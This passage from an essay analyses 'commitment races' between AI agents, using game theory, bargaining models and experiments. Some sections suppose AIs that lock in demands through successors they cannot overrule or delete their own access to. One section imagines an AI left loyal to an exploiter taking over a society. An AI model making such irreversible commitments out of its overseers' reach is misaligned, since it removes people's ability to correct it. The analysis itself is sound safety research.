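A commenter on the essay argued that refusing a rock is still worthwhile because it punishes the earlier decision to become one. Hiding that decision would stop working if many bargainers did it, as a participant in the 2009 exchange had said of disguised causal agents. The essay's author at first thought this impossible, since a rock's maker might be too simple to predict what a much more complex agent would do, but later thought it might work, because even a very complex agent may decide by simple rules, some of which a simpler mind could imagine.

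## Do later agents have to give way?

Premise 2 assumes that agents that commit later will give way, as a narrow consequentialist usually would when faced with a settled demand. Yudkowsky thinks a capable agent would instead refuse just often enough that the demand would not be worth making.

### Refusing some of the time

His example is the *ultimatum game*, in which two players have $10 to divide. A proposer names a split, and a responder either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Suppose the responder thinks $5 each is fair, but the proposer has bound himself to keep $6. The responder gets $4 by accepting and nothing by refusing, so a narrow consequentialist would accept. It would accept even if the proposer offered only $1.

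Commenting on *The Commitment Races problem*, Yudkowsky said that he would instead agree to a demand for $6 out of $10 with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer then averages slightly less than 6 × 5/6, or $5, which he could have had for certain by asking for it. The responder also does worse, averaging about $3.33 instead of the $4 she would get by always accepting.

More generally, if the proposer's fair share is *F* and he demands a larger amount *D*, the responder accepts with a probability just below *F*/*D*.

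| Proposer demands | Responder accepts with probability just below | Proposer's average | Responder's average | Responder's payoff if she always accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 5/6 | just under $5 | $3.33 | $4 |
| $7 | 5/7 | just under $5 | $2.14 | $3 |
| $8 | 5/8 | just under $5 | $1.25 | $2 |
| $9 | 5/9 | just under $5 | $0.56 | $1 |

In *Ultimatum Game*, Yudkowsky (2016) argues that the responder should not treat all low offers alike. If she accepted them all, proposers who could predict this would make low offers. If she refused them all, a one-cent disagreement about the fair split would leave both players with nothing. In his formula, she accepts with a probability slightly below the proposer's fair share divided by the amount he demands. When the fair share is $5, a proposer therefore expects about $4.99 from demanding $6 and $4.97 from demanding $9.

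Other policies would also deter greedy proposers. Mikhail Samin's essay *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* applies Yudkowsky's rule to threats in general. One of its readers suggested that the responder accept each offer with a probability equal to the share offered. An even split would still be the proposer's best choice, but the responder would reject half of all even splits. Yudkowsky's rule wastes much less, though it can't avoid waste altogether. Yudkowsky devised it in response to Stuart Armstrong's proof that no bargaining rule can both avoid waste and give the parties no reason to lie about what they want.

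The rule applies to threats, not warnings. A bank that says it will repossess a house if the mortgage goes unpaid would want to do so anyway, so a borrower gains nothing by defying it. Samin would apply the rule to someone who had in effect become a boulder in the road because they expected drivers to swerve, but not to a boulder that happens to roll there.

The responder must herself commit to refusing in this way, since once she has received the demand, she would do better to accept it. Her commitment deters only a proposer who foresees it. If he bound himself to keep $6 without knowing how she would respond, her refusals can't change his demand, and they cost both players money.

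A commitment race can start even if premise 2 is false, because agents only have to *expect* that others will give way. An early committer gets more than a fair share if the others do give way, but may end up in a fight if they don't.

### When refusal is a disaster

In the ultimatum game, a refusal costs the players only the money they hoped to get. Suppose instead that it leaves each of them with −100, as a war might. If the responder accepts a demand for 6 with probability *p*, the proposer averages 6*p* − 100(1 − *p*), or 106*p* − 100. This is less than the 5 from an even split when *p* is below 105/106. The responder can accept about 99% of the time and still make the demand unprofitable. Her average is then about 4 × 105/106 − 100/106, or 3.02.

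If the war were worse for both sides, she could risk it even less often, and her average would never fall below about 3. This policy is much milder than the one followed by Parfit's threat-ignorer, who refuses every time. But an agent that received a hundred such demands and treated each one this way would have about a 61% chance of at least one war.

How much the responder risks also depends on which agent a refusal would hurt more. Suppose a refusal leaves the proposer with −10 and the responder with −1,000. Because the proposer has less to lose, the responder has to refuse about one demand in 16 to deter him. If he makes the demand anyway, her average payoff is about −59.

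To follow the rule in Chicken, the second driver only has to act as though the first driver still had a steering wheel, or go straight very slightly more often. This deters the first driver from throwing the wheel out, but if it is already gone, the second driver does as badly as the blindfolded driver described earlier.

### How people respond

Many people refuse low offers in the ultimatum game, even when they will never meet the proposer again. In one set of results that Yudkowsky cites, responders became much less willing to accept as the offer fell.

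| Offer out of $10 | Share of responders who accepted | Proposer's average |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 96% | $4.80 |
| $4 | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 27% | $2.16 |
| $1 | 20% | $1.80 |

Proposers therefore gained nothing by offering less than half. But attitudes vary between groups. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* describes an experiment in which almost half of a group of Kenyan farmers rejected offers of 30%.

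People also seem to care about what the proposer could have done. They are far more likely to accept $2 when they know the experimenter did not allow the proposer to offer more. Yudkowsky's rule has the same feature, because refusing an offer that the proposer could not have improved would deter nobody.

Responders were harsher than the rule requires. They accepted $3 only 45% of the time, when 71% would have been low enough to deter the offer. Yudkowsky suggests that this harshness may make sense if some responders are too soft. Suppose most people accept $3 70% of the time, which gives a proposer $4.90 on average, but a few accept it 90% of the time, which gives him $6.30. If more than one responder in 14 is soft and the proposer can't tell which ones, offering $3 pays better than offering $5. The others then have to refuse more often to deter him.

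Better reasoners do not always do better when responding to offers. Among people who scored well on a test of whether they check their intuitive answers, about 92% accepted $4 out of $10. Offering them $4 earned a proposer $5.52 on average, compared with $4.95 for offering $5.

These results show that giving way is not a law of bargaining, though, like the earlier experiments, they tell us little about narrow consequentialists.

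### Agents that do not reason this way

Kokotajlo largely agreed with Yudkowsky about how a rational agent would behave. But Kokotajlo's argument is about narrow consequentialists, and an agent that turns down $4 to discourage greedy demands is not one. This answer defends premise 2 by limiting it to narrow consequentialists, so he also needs a reason to think that powerful AI systems might be agents of this kind.

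He suggested several ways an AI might come to choose its best response to what others have done. Most experts asked for a theory of rational choice would offer a standard one, which tells an agent to choose this way, and developers might build an AI around it. A young AI might also pick up the idea from its surroundings, as people do, or learn it because it works well when the AI acts alone and in many of its dealings with others. By the time the AI could change itself into something wiser, it might already be reasoning about commitment races and be caught in one.

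Dai's doubts apply even to ideal agents. Yudkowsky had described what he would do in one game, but Dai did not know how to turn that into a decision theory, even an informal one. Yudkowsky had also written that nobody had derived a formal solution from scratch. Dai thought it plausible that the answer to commitment races is for everyone to try to win them as cleverly as possible, perhaps with some trade and cooperation.

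The rule is hard to generalize. Suppose we change the ultimatum game slightly, so that the proposer can make a new offer after each refusal. If the responder judges every offer separately, the proposer can start by demanding $9 and lower his demand by a dollar each time she refuses. She will then accept less than half the money more than 99% of the time.

She could resolve to accept nothing worse than an even split after her first refusal. But then he can demand $9 and, if she refuses, offer $5, which gives him an average of about $7.22. In the discussion of *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, someone proposed refusing all opening offers, explaining the rule, and applying it only to the proposer's final offer. Another participant replied that a proposer may honestly return with a better offer, for example because his alternatives turned out worse than he had hoped. The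 responder can't always distinguish this from a tactic, so she must either miss some good deals or risk being exploited.

### Whose idea of fairness?

Yudkowsky's rule also depends on what each agent considers fair, and two agents may disagree. Suppose A and B both follow the rule, but A thinks an even split is fair, while B thinks B should get $7 of the $10 because B contributed more. If B proposes to keep $7, A accepts with a probability just below 5/7, so B averages about $5 and A about $2.14. If A proposes an even split, B thinks A is asking for $2 too much and accepts with a probability just below 3/5, so each averages about $3.

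A commenter on *Review planecrash*, a review of the fiction in which Yudkowsky explains the rule, denied that such agents are threatening each other, arguing that each is only making sure the other doesn't get more than a fair share. Even if that is right, the agents still lose $4 of the $10 on average when A makes the proposal.

Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, makes a broader objection in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023). DiGiovanni argues that committing to fair demands prevents conflict only if nearly all other agents adopt the same policy or choose their best response to it. But an agent that adopts the policy is itself refusing to choose its best response to others' demands, to avoid being exploited, so it can't be very confident that others won't refuse for the same reason.

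Soto described how B could examine A's idea of fairness and punish A more severely the further it was from B's own. For example, B might refuse to deal with anyone who insisted on an even split. A would then get nothing if it insisted on $5, but would get $3 if it adopted B's view. While A's rule is meant to make B change its demand, B's is meant to make A change the rule itself. A could in turn punish agents that punish others for their ideas of fairness, and B could respond to that. Each side has an argument for refusing to give way, and it is unclear whose should prevail.

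Yudkowsky denied that superintelligent agents would play a contest in which each picks a level of sophistication and the one that picks the higher level gets $9. He expected able agents to act so that opponents gain nothing by trying to be more sophisticated than them. If an opponent is foolish enough to play the contest, an able agent can refuse every offer below $9, whatever level the opponent picks.

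Soto granted that a superintelligent agent could do this and that most might, but saw no reason to think it likely. The principle that one should never reward an opponent for being more sophisticated is a higher-level idea of fairness, and other agents may not accept it. An AI that starts out believing that most others are simulating it and will adapt to it has a reason to be stubborn. An agent that refuses a stubborn opponent also loses whatever the opponent was offering, even if its own principles are better.

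Yudkowsky's optimism partly comes from the prisoner's dilemma. He had suspected that two perfectly rational agents who understood each other would find some way to avoid mutual defection, and he recommended suspecting that such agents would find a way out of commitment races too. But the prisoner's dilemma has an obvious outcome to aim for, mutual cooperation, whereas bargaining has many outcomes that are better for both sides than a fight, and the two sides disagree about which to choose. DiGiovanni adds that agents in a commitment race don't yet understand each other when they choose their policies.

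DiGiovanni thinks the crux of the disagreement may be whether all superintelligent agents will converge on the same way of making decisions, and expect each other to. Even agents that follow the same decision theory might not converge, because they could model the situation differently or give weight to different evidence. They might also have learned to bargain among different kinds of agents, where firmness worked for one and flexibility for the other.

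### Avoiding exploitation and avoiding harm

Exploiting an agent means benefiting at its expense, so, as Kokotajlo remarks, nobody can exploit a rock. Nobody can use threats to exploit an agent that never gives in to them either, but such an agent can still be harmed. It may meet an opponent that has already bound itself to attack anyone who refuses its demands. The attack would hurt the agent even though the opponent gains nothing from it.

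The opponent may also have acted reasonably. When it made its commitment, most agents may have seemed likely to yield, and the attack is the bad outcome it risked.

How much this matters depends on how many such opponents there are. In the earlier case, where a refusal leaves each side with −100, suppose every opponent demands either 5 or 6. Some foresee the responder's policy and demand 6 only if doing so leaves them better off. The others have already bound themselves to demand 6 whatever she does.

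| Responder's policy towards a demand for 6 | Her average against an opponent that foresees the policy | Her average against an opponent already bound | Better than always accepting if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always accept | 4 | 4 | – |
| Refuse just over one time in 106 | 5 | 3.02 | Fewer than about 50% are already bound |
| Always refuse | 5 | −100 | Fewer than about 1% are already bound |

Both policies of refusal make the responder unexploitable in this game, but occasional refusal is far less dangerous. It can still be dangerous if she has much more to lose than her opponents. For example, if a refusal leaves the proposer with −10 and the responder with −1,000, occasional refusal stops being worthwhile for her once about 1.6% of opponents are already bound.

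Kokotajlo makes a similar point without numbers. A narrow consequentialist deciding how to bind itself will choose to be unexploitable only if it expects to meet few opponents that would attack it anyway. The logic of commitment races does not guarantee that such opponents will be few. Other agents might resist because they value justice for its own sake, and he notes that even a consequentialist could value justice this way.

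He also sketched a design for an agent that resists exploitation. It would choose the action with the best expected consequences, but never one that a built-in classifier marked as giving in to exploitation. Opponents might find demands that the classifier missed, and a crude classifier would also make the agent reject reasonable requests. Kokotajlo thought these problems might not be hard to solve, since an agent facing far more intelligent opponents is probably in trouble anyway. But another commenter pointed out that the agent's opponents might adopt equally rigid rules against compromise, in which case it would avoid exploitation but not conflict.

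### Would narrow consequentialists last?

Kokotajlo later came to think that narrow consequentialism is unstable. He called it "a repulsor state, not an attractor state", because an agent that understands commitment races can see that being a narrow consequentialist makes it a target. He also doubts that realistic agents will start out that way unless someone builds them to, because evolution, culture or training will probably have given them some defences against exploitation.

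The more common such defences are, the less reason agents have to bully. An agent that expects to meet only narrow consequentialists has a strong incentive to make extreme demands, but if it expects resistance, it can foresee wasted resources, frequent fights and perhaps an alliance against it.

Kokotajlo also finds hope in human history. People from different cultures have long had to deal with each other, and AI systems could study which ideas of fairness worked. Societies can also limit extortion even when most individuals would give in. Most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they loved, but kidnapping is not a major problem in most countries because governments suppress it.

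One reader was less hopeful about AI systems that learn from people or defer to them. People often give in to threats, and the threats that AI makes possible may be unlike any they have faced. Victims could also lose much more than they do now. An exploiter today usually has to keep its victims alive and reasonably content if it wants them to work. But if a society can build advanced AI, an exploiter could demand that it build an AI loyal to the exploiter and let that AI take over. Kokotajlo agreed that much of the risk he sees of very bad conflict comes from AI systems that defer to people, but he thought even more might come from people building narrow consequentialists, knowingly or not.

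The instability of narrow consequentialism removes only some of the danger. An agent that no longer wants to be a target can bind itself to resist bullying, but Kokotajlo points out that defensive commitments, like aggressive ones, are worth making early. Two agents that rush to protect themselves may therefore still fight if they disagree about what counts as bullying.

Yudkowsky's reply removes the danger only if nearly all agents powerful enough to cause a catastrophe resist greedy demands, have similar ideas of fairness, and can foresee each other's policies before they bind themselves. He has given reasons to hope that rational agents could meet these conditions, but not that the first powerful AI systems will.

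It would be enough for Kokotajlo's argument if a few powerful agents bound themselves because they expected to meet some narrow consequentialists, even if most agents were not narrow consequentialists. But he would have to show that agents who bind themselves this way are likely to exist and that the others could not contain them without losing much. If both sides have about the same amount to lose, the others can deal with a few stubborn agents by occasionally refusing to give way, with modest losses on average. Occasional refusal does not help when two stubborn agents meet.

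DiGiovanni rejects Yudkowsky's argument but also expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict. More agents will accept a fair demand than an unfair one, so greedy demands are usually riskier. But possible minds vary widely, and an AI with values very different from ours might think the gains from exploiting others are worth the risk of war.

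## How incompatible demands lock in conflict

Two agents can bind themselves to a conflict that both want to avoid. In a simple example from the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 research agenda, two AIs want the same resource, and each can build a successor that will demand 60% of it whatever happens. Each AI hopes the other will still be free to settle for 40%. Each can check what the other has built, but checking takes time. If both build their successors before either has finished checking, the successors will together demand 120% of the resource.

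Suppose checking takes three days, and each AI locks in its demand at a random moment in the same 30 days. They clash if the two moments fall within three days of each other, which happens about 19% of the time. If checking takes one day, they clash about 7% of the time. Faster checking helps less if the AIs are racing, because each will try to lock in its demand early instead of at a random moment. If both do so on the first day, even a one-day check is too slow to prevent a clash.

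### A way out that others can see

Each AI could instead bind its successor to demand 60% unless the other side turns out to have made an incompatible commitment. The Center on Long-Term Risk doubts that this would solve the problem. An AI may expect the other to notice the exception and exploit it by demanding more, so it may commit without one.

Suppose the resource is worth 100, and two AIs that both withdraw then split it evenly.

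| | B withdraws if demands clash | B never withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| **A withdraws if demands clash** | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| **A never withdraws** | 60, 40 | Conflict |

The exit clause works like the steering wheel in Chicken. It protects A from war, but it also makes it safe for B to make a large demand. If B knows that A will withdraw, it can demand 90 instead of 60 and leave A with 10. An AI that never meant to exploit anyone might therefore leave out the clause to protect itself, and if both AIs do so, neither can back down to prevent the clash.

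### Two ideas of a fair share

Both AIs in that example ask for more than half, but demands can clash even without greed. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo describes two AIs that bind themselves to punish bullies but disagree about what bullying is. One objects to any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, and the other objects to any demand above the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet, the result is all-out war.

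Both of these are *bargaining solutions*, rules that pick one division as the right one. The Nash solution is the division with the largest product of the two sides' gains, measured from what they would get without a deal. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. Both rules give an even split when two identical parties divide a sum of money, but they can differ when the situation is asymmetric.

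Suppose A and B each get 0 if they make no deal. Their best deals lie on two line segments, one from (0, 10) to (6, 8) and the other from (6, 8) to (10, 0), where A's payoff comes first. They can also choose any worse deal. For each unit A gains, B loses a third of a unit along the first segment and two units along the second.

The product of their payoffs rises along the first line and falls along the second, so the Nash solution is the corner, (6, 8). Each side could have hoped for at most 10, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives them equal amounts, and the most they can both get is 6.67.

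| Rule | A gets | B gets | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 6 | 8 | 48 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 6.67 | 6.67 | 44.4 |

Suppose A has bound itself to the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule and B to the Nash rule. A insists on 6.67, which leaves at most 6.67 for B, but B insists on 8, which leaves at most 6 for A. Under A's rule, B is asking for 1.33 too much, and under B's rule, A is asking for 0.67 too much. Each has promised to punish bullies and believes the other is one, so when A begins to punish B, B sees the punishment as a bully's attack on an innocent party.

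A could end the dispute by giving up 0.67, and B could end it by giving up 1.33. If they fail to agree, A loses at least 6 and B at least 6.67, even before either punishes the other.

Both rules are reasonable, but each can produce a result that one side can object to. Suppose that the deal (6, 8) was not available at first, and that the best deals ran straight from (0, 10) to (6.67, 6.67) and from there to (10, 0). Both rules would then give each side 6.67. When (6, 8) becomes available, the Nash rule switches to it, and A can reasonably object to ending up worse off when the two sides have only gained options. B can object to the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. Suppose that (6, 8) is available, but every deal that gives A more than 6.67 disappears. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule had not chosen any of those deals, yet it now cuts A's share from 6.67 to about 5.45, because the most A could get has fallen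 from 10 to 6.67. The Nash rule still picks (6, 8).

With more thought, both agents might foresee the clash and make their punishments milder or their definitions of bullying less exact. They still might not arrive at the same rule, because each rule satisfies a principle that the other breaks.

The two rules lead to war only when each agent holds the one that favours it. If A instead followed the Nash rule and B the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, A would ask for 6 and B for 6.67, and both could get what they asked for with something left over. Agents that choose their rules before they know whom they will meet can't tell which rule will favour them, so they might clash in some encounters and agree easily in others. If they or their designers already know roughly what they will be bargaining over, they have a reason to find the more profitable rule more convincing.

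### Bargaining models that end in conflict

Schelling had described clashes between committed bargainers in words, and in 1982 the economist Vincent Crawford built a formal model of them. Two bargainers make demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each can stand firm or back down at a cost. Dutta (2011) explains in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* that Crawford assumed each bargainer knows only its own cost of backing down. Under that assumption, the bargainers may fail to agree, and if high costs are unlikely, every equilibrium includes some chance of failure.

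A bargainer who can probably back down without losing much has little to lose by starting with a large demand, so being able to retreat easily does not necessarily make bargaining safer. Crawford's result also depends on what the two sides know. Chlaß and Miettinen note that when both sides know what either would lose by backing down, and chance plays no part, models typically predict that commitments affect who gets more but do not prevent a deal.

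In *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008) studied bargainers who can try to bind themselves at a small cost but may fail. In a simple version, two bargainers have 10 to divide, and each attempt to bind oneself works with probability *q*, which is less than 1. If neither succeeds, they split the 10 evenly. If only one does, the other takes what is left. If both are bound to incompatible demands, they get nothing.

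Trying to bind oneself to a demand of 5 or less is pointless, because it costs something and never brings more than waiting would. Anyone who tries will therefore demand more than 5, and any two such demands are incompatible. If both sides are bound, each gets nothing, whether it demanded 6 or 10. If only one side is bound, it gets more by demanding more, so anyone who tries to bind themselves will demand everything.

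Each bargainer must then decide whether to try to bind itself. If the other side has bound itself to take everything, a bargainer gets nothing whether it tries or waits. If the other side is free, a successful attempt brings 10 instead of 5. Both therefore try, as long as the attempt itself reduces their payoff by a small enough amount, and end up in conflict with probability *q*².

| Chance that an attempt works | Chance of conflict | Each side's average if both try | Average for a side that waits while the other tries |
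|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 4.95 | 4.50 |
| 50% | 25% | 3.75 | 2.50 |
| 90% | 81% | 0.95 | 0.50 |

These averages leave out the small amount each side gives up by trying to commit. If neither side could commit, each would get 5. When attempts work 90% of the time, the two sides lose on average about four fifths of what they could have shared, even though neither has misjudged the odds.

If attempts to commit never fail, Ellingsen and Miettinen find three possible outcomes: one side takes everything, the other side does, or conflict is highly likely. A bargainer who is certain that the other will be bound has no reason to spend resources on its own attempt, so one side might commit while the other does not. A slight chance of failure removes this way of avoiding conflict, because each side then has some hope that the other will not be bound.

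*Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* points out that Ellingsen and Miettinen allow commitments only before negotiations begin. That would fit the AIs that lock in demands of 60% before they talk. A larger difference from Kokotajlo's disasters is that conflict in this model is no worse than giving the other side everything. Suppose conflict instead leaves each bargainer with −10. If one bargainer tries to commit, the other does better by trying too only when *q* is below a third. Above that, the bargainers are in a game of Chicken, like the agents in the timing game when their demands were likely to clash. The model therefore explains why rational bargainers would often waste what they could have shared, but it gives less reason to expect them to knowingly risk ruin.

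With more than two parties, the result depends on how many must agree. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* models several players who can each declare that they will reject any share below some minimum, though the declaration may not end up binding them. If a majority is enough, no equilibrium is wasteful, presumably because the others can leave out a player who asks for too much. If everyone must agree, a wasteful equilibrium always exists, and one without waste exists only if declarations are likely enough to bind and there are few enough players. Peace between several well-armed AIs would be closer to the case where everyone must agree, since any of them could start a war if it were left out.

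People do better than these models predict, at least in the 12-euro experiment, where most of those who could commit asked for about half. Chlaß and Miettinen also describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which responders chose both a minimum offer and a penalty for accepting less. The responders often made the penalty too small to bind them fully, and they committed in much the same way whether or not they knew what the proposer had committed to. The danger of a clash therefore does not seem to have influenced them much, which is less encouraging because two agents who ignore each other's commitments can avoid a clash only by asking for little.

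### Fearon's causes of war

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) raised a similar puzzle about why rational states ever fight, given that fighting is costly. Suppose two states are dividing $100. If either goes to war, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth $30 to each state on average (half of $100, minus $20), so both would do better with any split that gives each more than $30. Such splits exist whenever war is costly, provided that the states can divide the stakes finely and do not enjoy gambling. A good explanation of war therefore has to show what stops states from choosing one.

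Fearon found two convincing answers. The first is that states may have private information about their strength or willingness to fight, and a reason to lie about it. If each state in the example felt certain of winning, each would refuse anything less than $80, and no split could satisfy both. They could try to correct this by talking, but a weak state would also claim to be strong to get a better deal.

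States may also fight because they can't credibly promise to keep an agreement. Suppose two states are dividing $100, war costs each of them $20, and whichever attacks first wins 60% of the time. A surprise attack is then worth $40 on average, so a split is safe only if it gives each state at least that much. If the first attacker wins more than 70% of the time, a surprise attack is worth more than $50, and no split can give both states enough. Both would still prefer many of the splits to war, but neither can trust the other not to attack.

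In this "commitment problem", states fight because they cannot bind themselves to keep the peace. Agents in a commitment race fight for almost the opposite reason, which is that they have already bound themselves to demands that clash. The power to commit could prevent some of Fearon's wars. In a preventive war, a declining state attacks because its rival will be able to demand more once it has grown stronger, and the rival cannot promise to hold back. Fearon notes that the attack would also be unnecessary if the declining state could commit to fight later rather than accept those larger demands. A device that lets AIs bind themselves might therefore remove this cause of war but also let them lock in incompatible demands.

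A commitment race more closely resembles a third explanation, that some stakes may be impossible to divide, which Fearon thought possible but less convincing. Slantchev (2005), in *Causes of War*, imagines a territory with an oil well worth $8 billion and a river worth $2 billion. A can expect $4.5 billion from a war and B can expect $2.5 billion, so neither will settle for the river alone. But A could take the oil and give B the river and $1 billion, which would leave both better off than war. Because such payments are possible, both Fearon and Slantchev doubt that indivisible stakes explain many wars.

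Slantchev adds, however, that a side can make something indivisible on purpose. It might declare that a city can never be shared, and require a national referendum before anyone may give up part of it. The other side then has to concede the whole city to avoid war. If both sides do this, bargaining is likely to break down. The same would happen in the $100 example if each state bound itself to accept no less than $60. The splits that both states preferred to war would still be physically possible, but the states could no longer choose any of them.

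Private information matters too, because each agent commits without knowing what the other has committed to. But Fearon's states want to hide some of what they know, while an agent in a race wants others to learn of its commitment as soon as possible. The conflict arises because the other agent learns of it only after making its own commitment. Kokotajlo's two punishers would fight even if they knew everything about each other's strength and payoffs when they met.

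Fearon thought it far-fetched that a few states facing only a coordination problem would miss an outcome they all preferred, since they could talk to each other. That seems right if they talk before committing, but in a commitment race they commit first.

### Learning agents with different ideas of fairness

The clash between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules is a thought experiment, but researchers have produced something like it in small learning systems. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) trained agents separately and then had them play together, as might happen if two companies each built an AI to negotiate for them.

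One of their games was a lopsided version of "Bach or Stravinsky", in which two players want to go to the same concert. If both choose Bach, the first gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they choose differently, both get nothing. Bach gives the largest total, and Stravinsky gives the most to whoever is worse off. Tossing a coin to decide gives them 3 and 1.5 on average, the largest product of the two players' payoffs. Each of these three options is therefore fair under some reasonable *welfare function*, a rule that scores outcomes by how good they are for everyone together.

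In the other bargaining game, coins appeared on a grid, and the players could collect some of them only by moving onto them together. Always doing so gave the largest total but benefited one player more than the other, so a welfare function that penalized inequality allowed the disadvantaged player to take some coins alone.

For comparison, the agents also played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and an ordinary coin game, each of which has only one obvious way to cooperate. Separately trained agents usually cooperated in these games. In the bargaining games, they did slightly worse with separately trained partners that had the same welfare function, and much worse with partners that had a different one.

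Stastny and colleagues reported scores for agents playing the coin game with bargaining, on a scale where 0 means cooperation failed and 1 is the best possible result under one of the two welfare functions. The agents followed a form of tit-for-tat, in which each cooperated according to its own welfare function and punished partners that seemed to depart from it.

| Welfare functions of the two agents | Score |
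|---|---|
| Both maximize the total | 0.82 |
| Both penalize inequality | 0.95 |
| Different, one way round | 0.12 |
| Different, the other way round | 0.92 |

The last two rows involve the same pair of welfare functions, with the players swapped. The reason that applied to Kokotajlo's punishers probably explains the huge difference. A disadvantaged player that penalizes inequality takes coins that its partner thinks it should leave alone, while an advantaged player that penalizes inequality allows its partner more than the partner tries to take. Stastny and colleagues did see agents treat a partner's attempts to follow a different but impartial standard as cheating, and punish them.

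They then built more flexible agents, which accepted either welfare function. If a flexible agent detected that its partner was following the other function, it chose again at random between the two, and it punished only behaviour that fitted neither. Pairs with at least one flexible agent scored between 0.69 and 0.95. But a flexible agent paired with an inflexible one ends up following its partner's welfare function. Designers who know this have a reason to build inflexible agents, just as the AIs that demanded 60% had a reason to leave out the exit clause. Stastny and colleagues proved that a version of this trade-off remains even if the agents can send each other messages. Beyond a certain point, an agent can cooperate with more kinds of partner only by becoming exploitable.

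The agents were small neural networks playing simple games, and they could see each other's payoffs. The researchers assigned the tit-for-tat agents their welfare functions rather than letting the agents choose them, so the experiments don't test whether agents would commit too early. They do support part of premise 5 by showing that two agents built to cooperate can punish each other when they disagree about what cooperation requires.

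### What makes lock-in last

A clash of demands becomes *lock-in* when neither side can withdraw, even if both would prefer to. Many commitments are only temporary. *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) models bargainers whose commitments wear off at random times, after which they can make new ones. The bargainers fight a war of attrition, in which each holds out in the hope that the other will become free first. The model predicts delay but not permanent deadlock, which would require commitments that do not wear off.

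Punishment clauses can make a clash permanent. Suppose two agents play the concert game repeatedly, one bound to Bach and the other to Stravinsky. Each has also resolved to respond to any departure from its standard by punishing the other forever. In the first round they choose differently, so each sees a departure. Each agent's harshest punishment is to keep choosing its own composer, so they get nothing in any round, although either concert would be better for both. Stastny and colleagues proved more generally that, in a broad class of repeated bargaining games, agents can each follow a policy that is best by their own welfare function and still punish each other forever.

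Handing a commitment to a successor can also make it last. The AI that built a successor to demand 60% may soon regret it, but by then the successor makes the decisions, and its maker designed it not to reconsider. If the maker could still overrule the successor, the other side would have less reason to believe the demand.

The people who could have released an AI from its commitment may also be gone. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines developers who sensibly forbid their AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then wipes out humanity, nobody is left to approve a change that might make the conflict less harmful. The developers could have made an exception for cases where the AI couldn't consult anyone, but only if they had thought of it beforehand.

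Even agents that can withdraw need a safe way to do it. In Schelling's house example, the third party to the buyer's bet could release him. A commitment written into an AI's own code may have no such third party. If one side withdraws alone, the other gets what it demanded, so each would rather the other went first. They could withdraw together, but each would need to check that the other had done so, perhaps in the middle of a war. In acausal bargaining, where agents never communicate, they could not propose a joint withdrawal.

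A safe Pareto improvement is meant to limit the damage from incompatible demands without requiring the two sides to agree on what is fair. In one of the Center on Long-Term Risk's examples, two agents are negotiating over the values of a successor, and one demands 50% while the other demands 80%. By default, this clash would end with the second agent setting off a doomsday device. Before bargaining, each agent could adopt a program that makes the same demand but accepts a less destructive outcome if the demands clash and both programs have proposed that outcome. In this example, the agents would still fight for control, but without the doomsday device. Neither has lowered its demand, so neither has become easier to exploit, and both are better off if talks fail. The scheme assumes that the agents can make such conditional commitments credibly, that they will settle on the same fallback, and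 that neither will raise its demand because a clash has become less frightening, the same danger that made the exit clause unattractive. The agents must also adopt it before they make commitments that rule it out. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AIs to use such schemes by default, but thinks that the AIs or the people overseeing them might first make this impossible by mistake.

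## Would early AI systems know enough to wait?

Making a binding commitment is much easier than acquiring *bargaining judgement*, the ability to tell which commitments are wise, when to make them and what one may have overlooked. The Soviet Union built Perimeter with Cold War electronics, and an AI could do something similar by handing a decision to a simple program and deleting its own access to the program. Premise 4 is most plausible if AI systems can make commitments that matter well before they have bargaining judgement.

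Clifton thinks that if several developers advance side by side, early systems might be able to start destructive conflicts before they can examine an opponent's inner workings or reflect on their own thinking well enough to foresee such conflicts. But these systems also couldn't yet modify themselves or design complete successors, so they may be unable to commit as firmly as Kokotajlo imagines. That would shorten the dangerous period, unless people bound them to commitments.

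### Why judgement might come late

Training improves the abilities that developers can test. When a program fails, the error usually shows up at once, and developers can generate millions of similar programming exercises. A bad commitment is harder to detect, because it can seem to succeed until the agent faces an opponent who won't yield.

Suppose an AI trains on 1,000 simulated negotiations. It gains 1 point each time it insists on its own terms, except against the one opponent in 10,000 that fights back, when it loses 20,000. On average, insisting loses the AI about 1 point per negotiation. But there is a 90% chance that it meets no such opponent during training, in which case insisting will have gained it a point every time. Developers could include more of these opponents in training, but only the kinds they had thought of.

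Training can also give agents a reason to hurt themselves in order to hurt their opponents more. Clifton points out that this happens if developers keep the agents that do best relative to their opponents. An agent that gives up 1 point to make its opponent lose 3 improves its relative score by 2.

Skill at other tasks may not make an AI much better at bargaining. DiGiovanni contrasts bargaining with *collective action problems*, in which everyone wants the same outcome and only has to work out how to reach it. Greater ability should help with those, much as it helps with building a bridge. In bargaining, the obstacle is another agent who wants something different and may be getting more capable too. DiGiovanni adds that an AI could become powerful enough for its bargains to be dangerous without being especially good at bargaining.

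AI systems will presumably get plenty of practice at ordinary negotiation, since companies have an obvious use for it. But ordinary negotiators have courts, repeat customers and the option of walking away. An AI that learned to bargain under those conditions might not notice which of its habits depended on them.

### Possibilities an agent has not thought of

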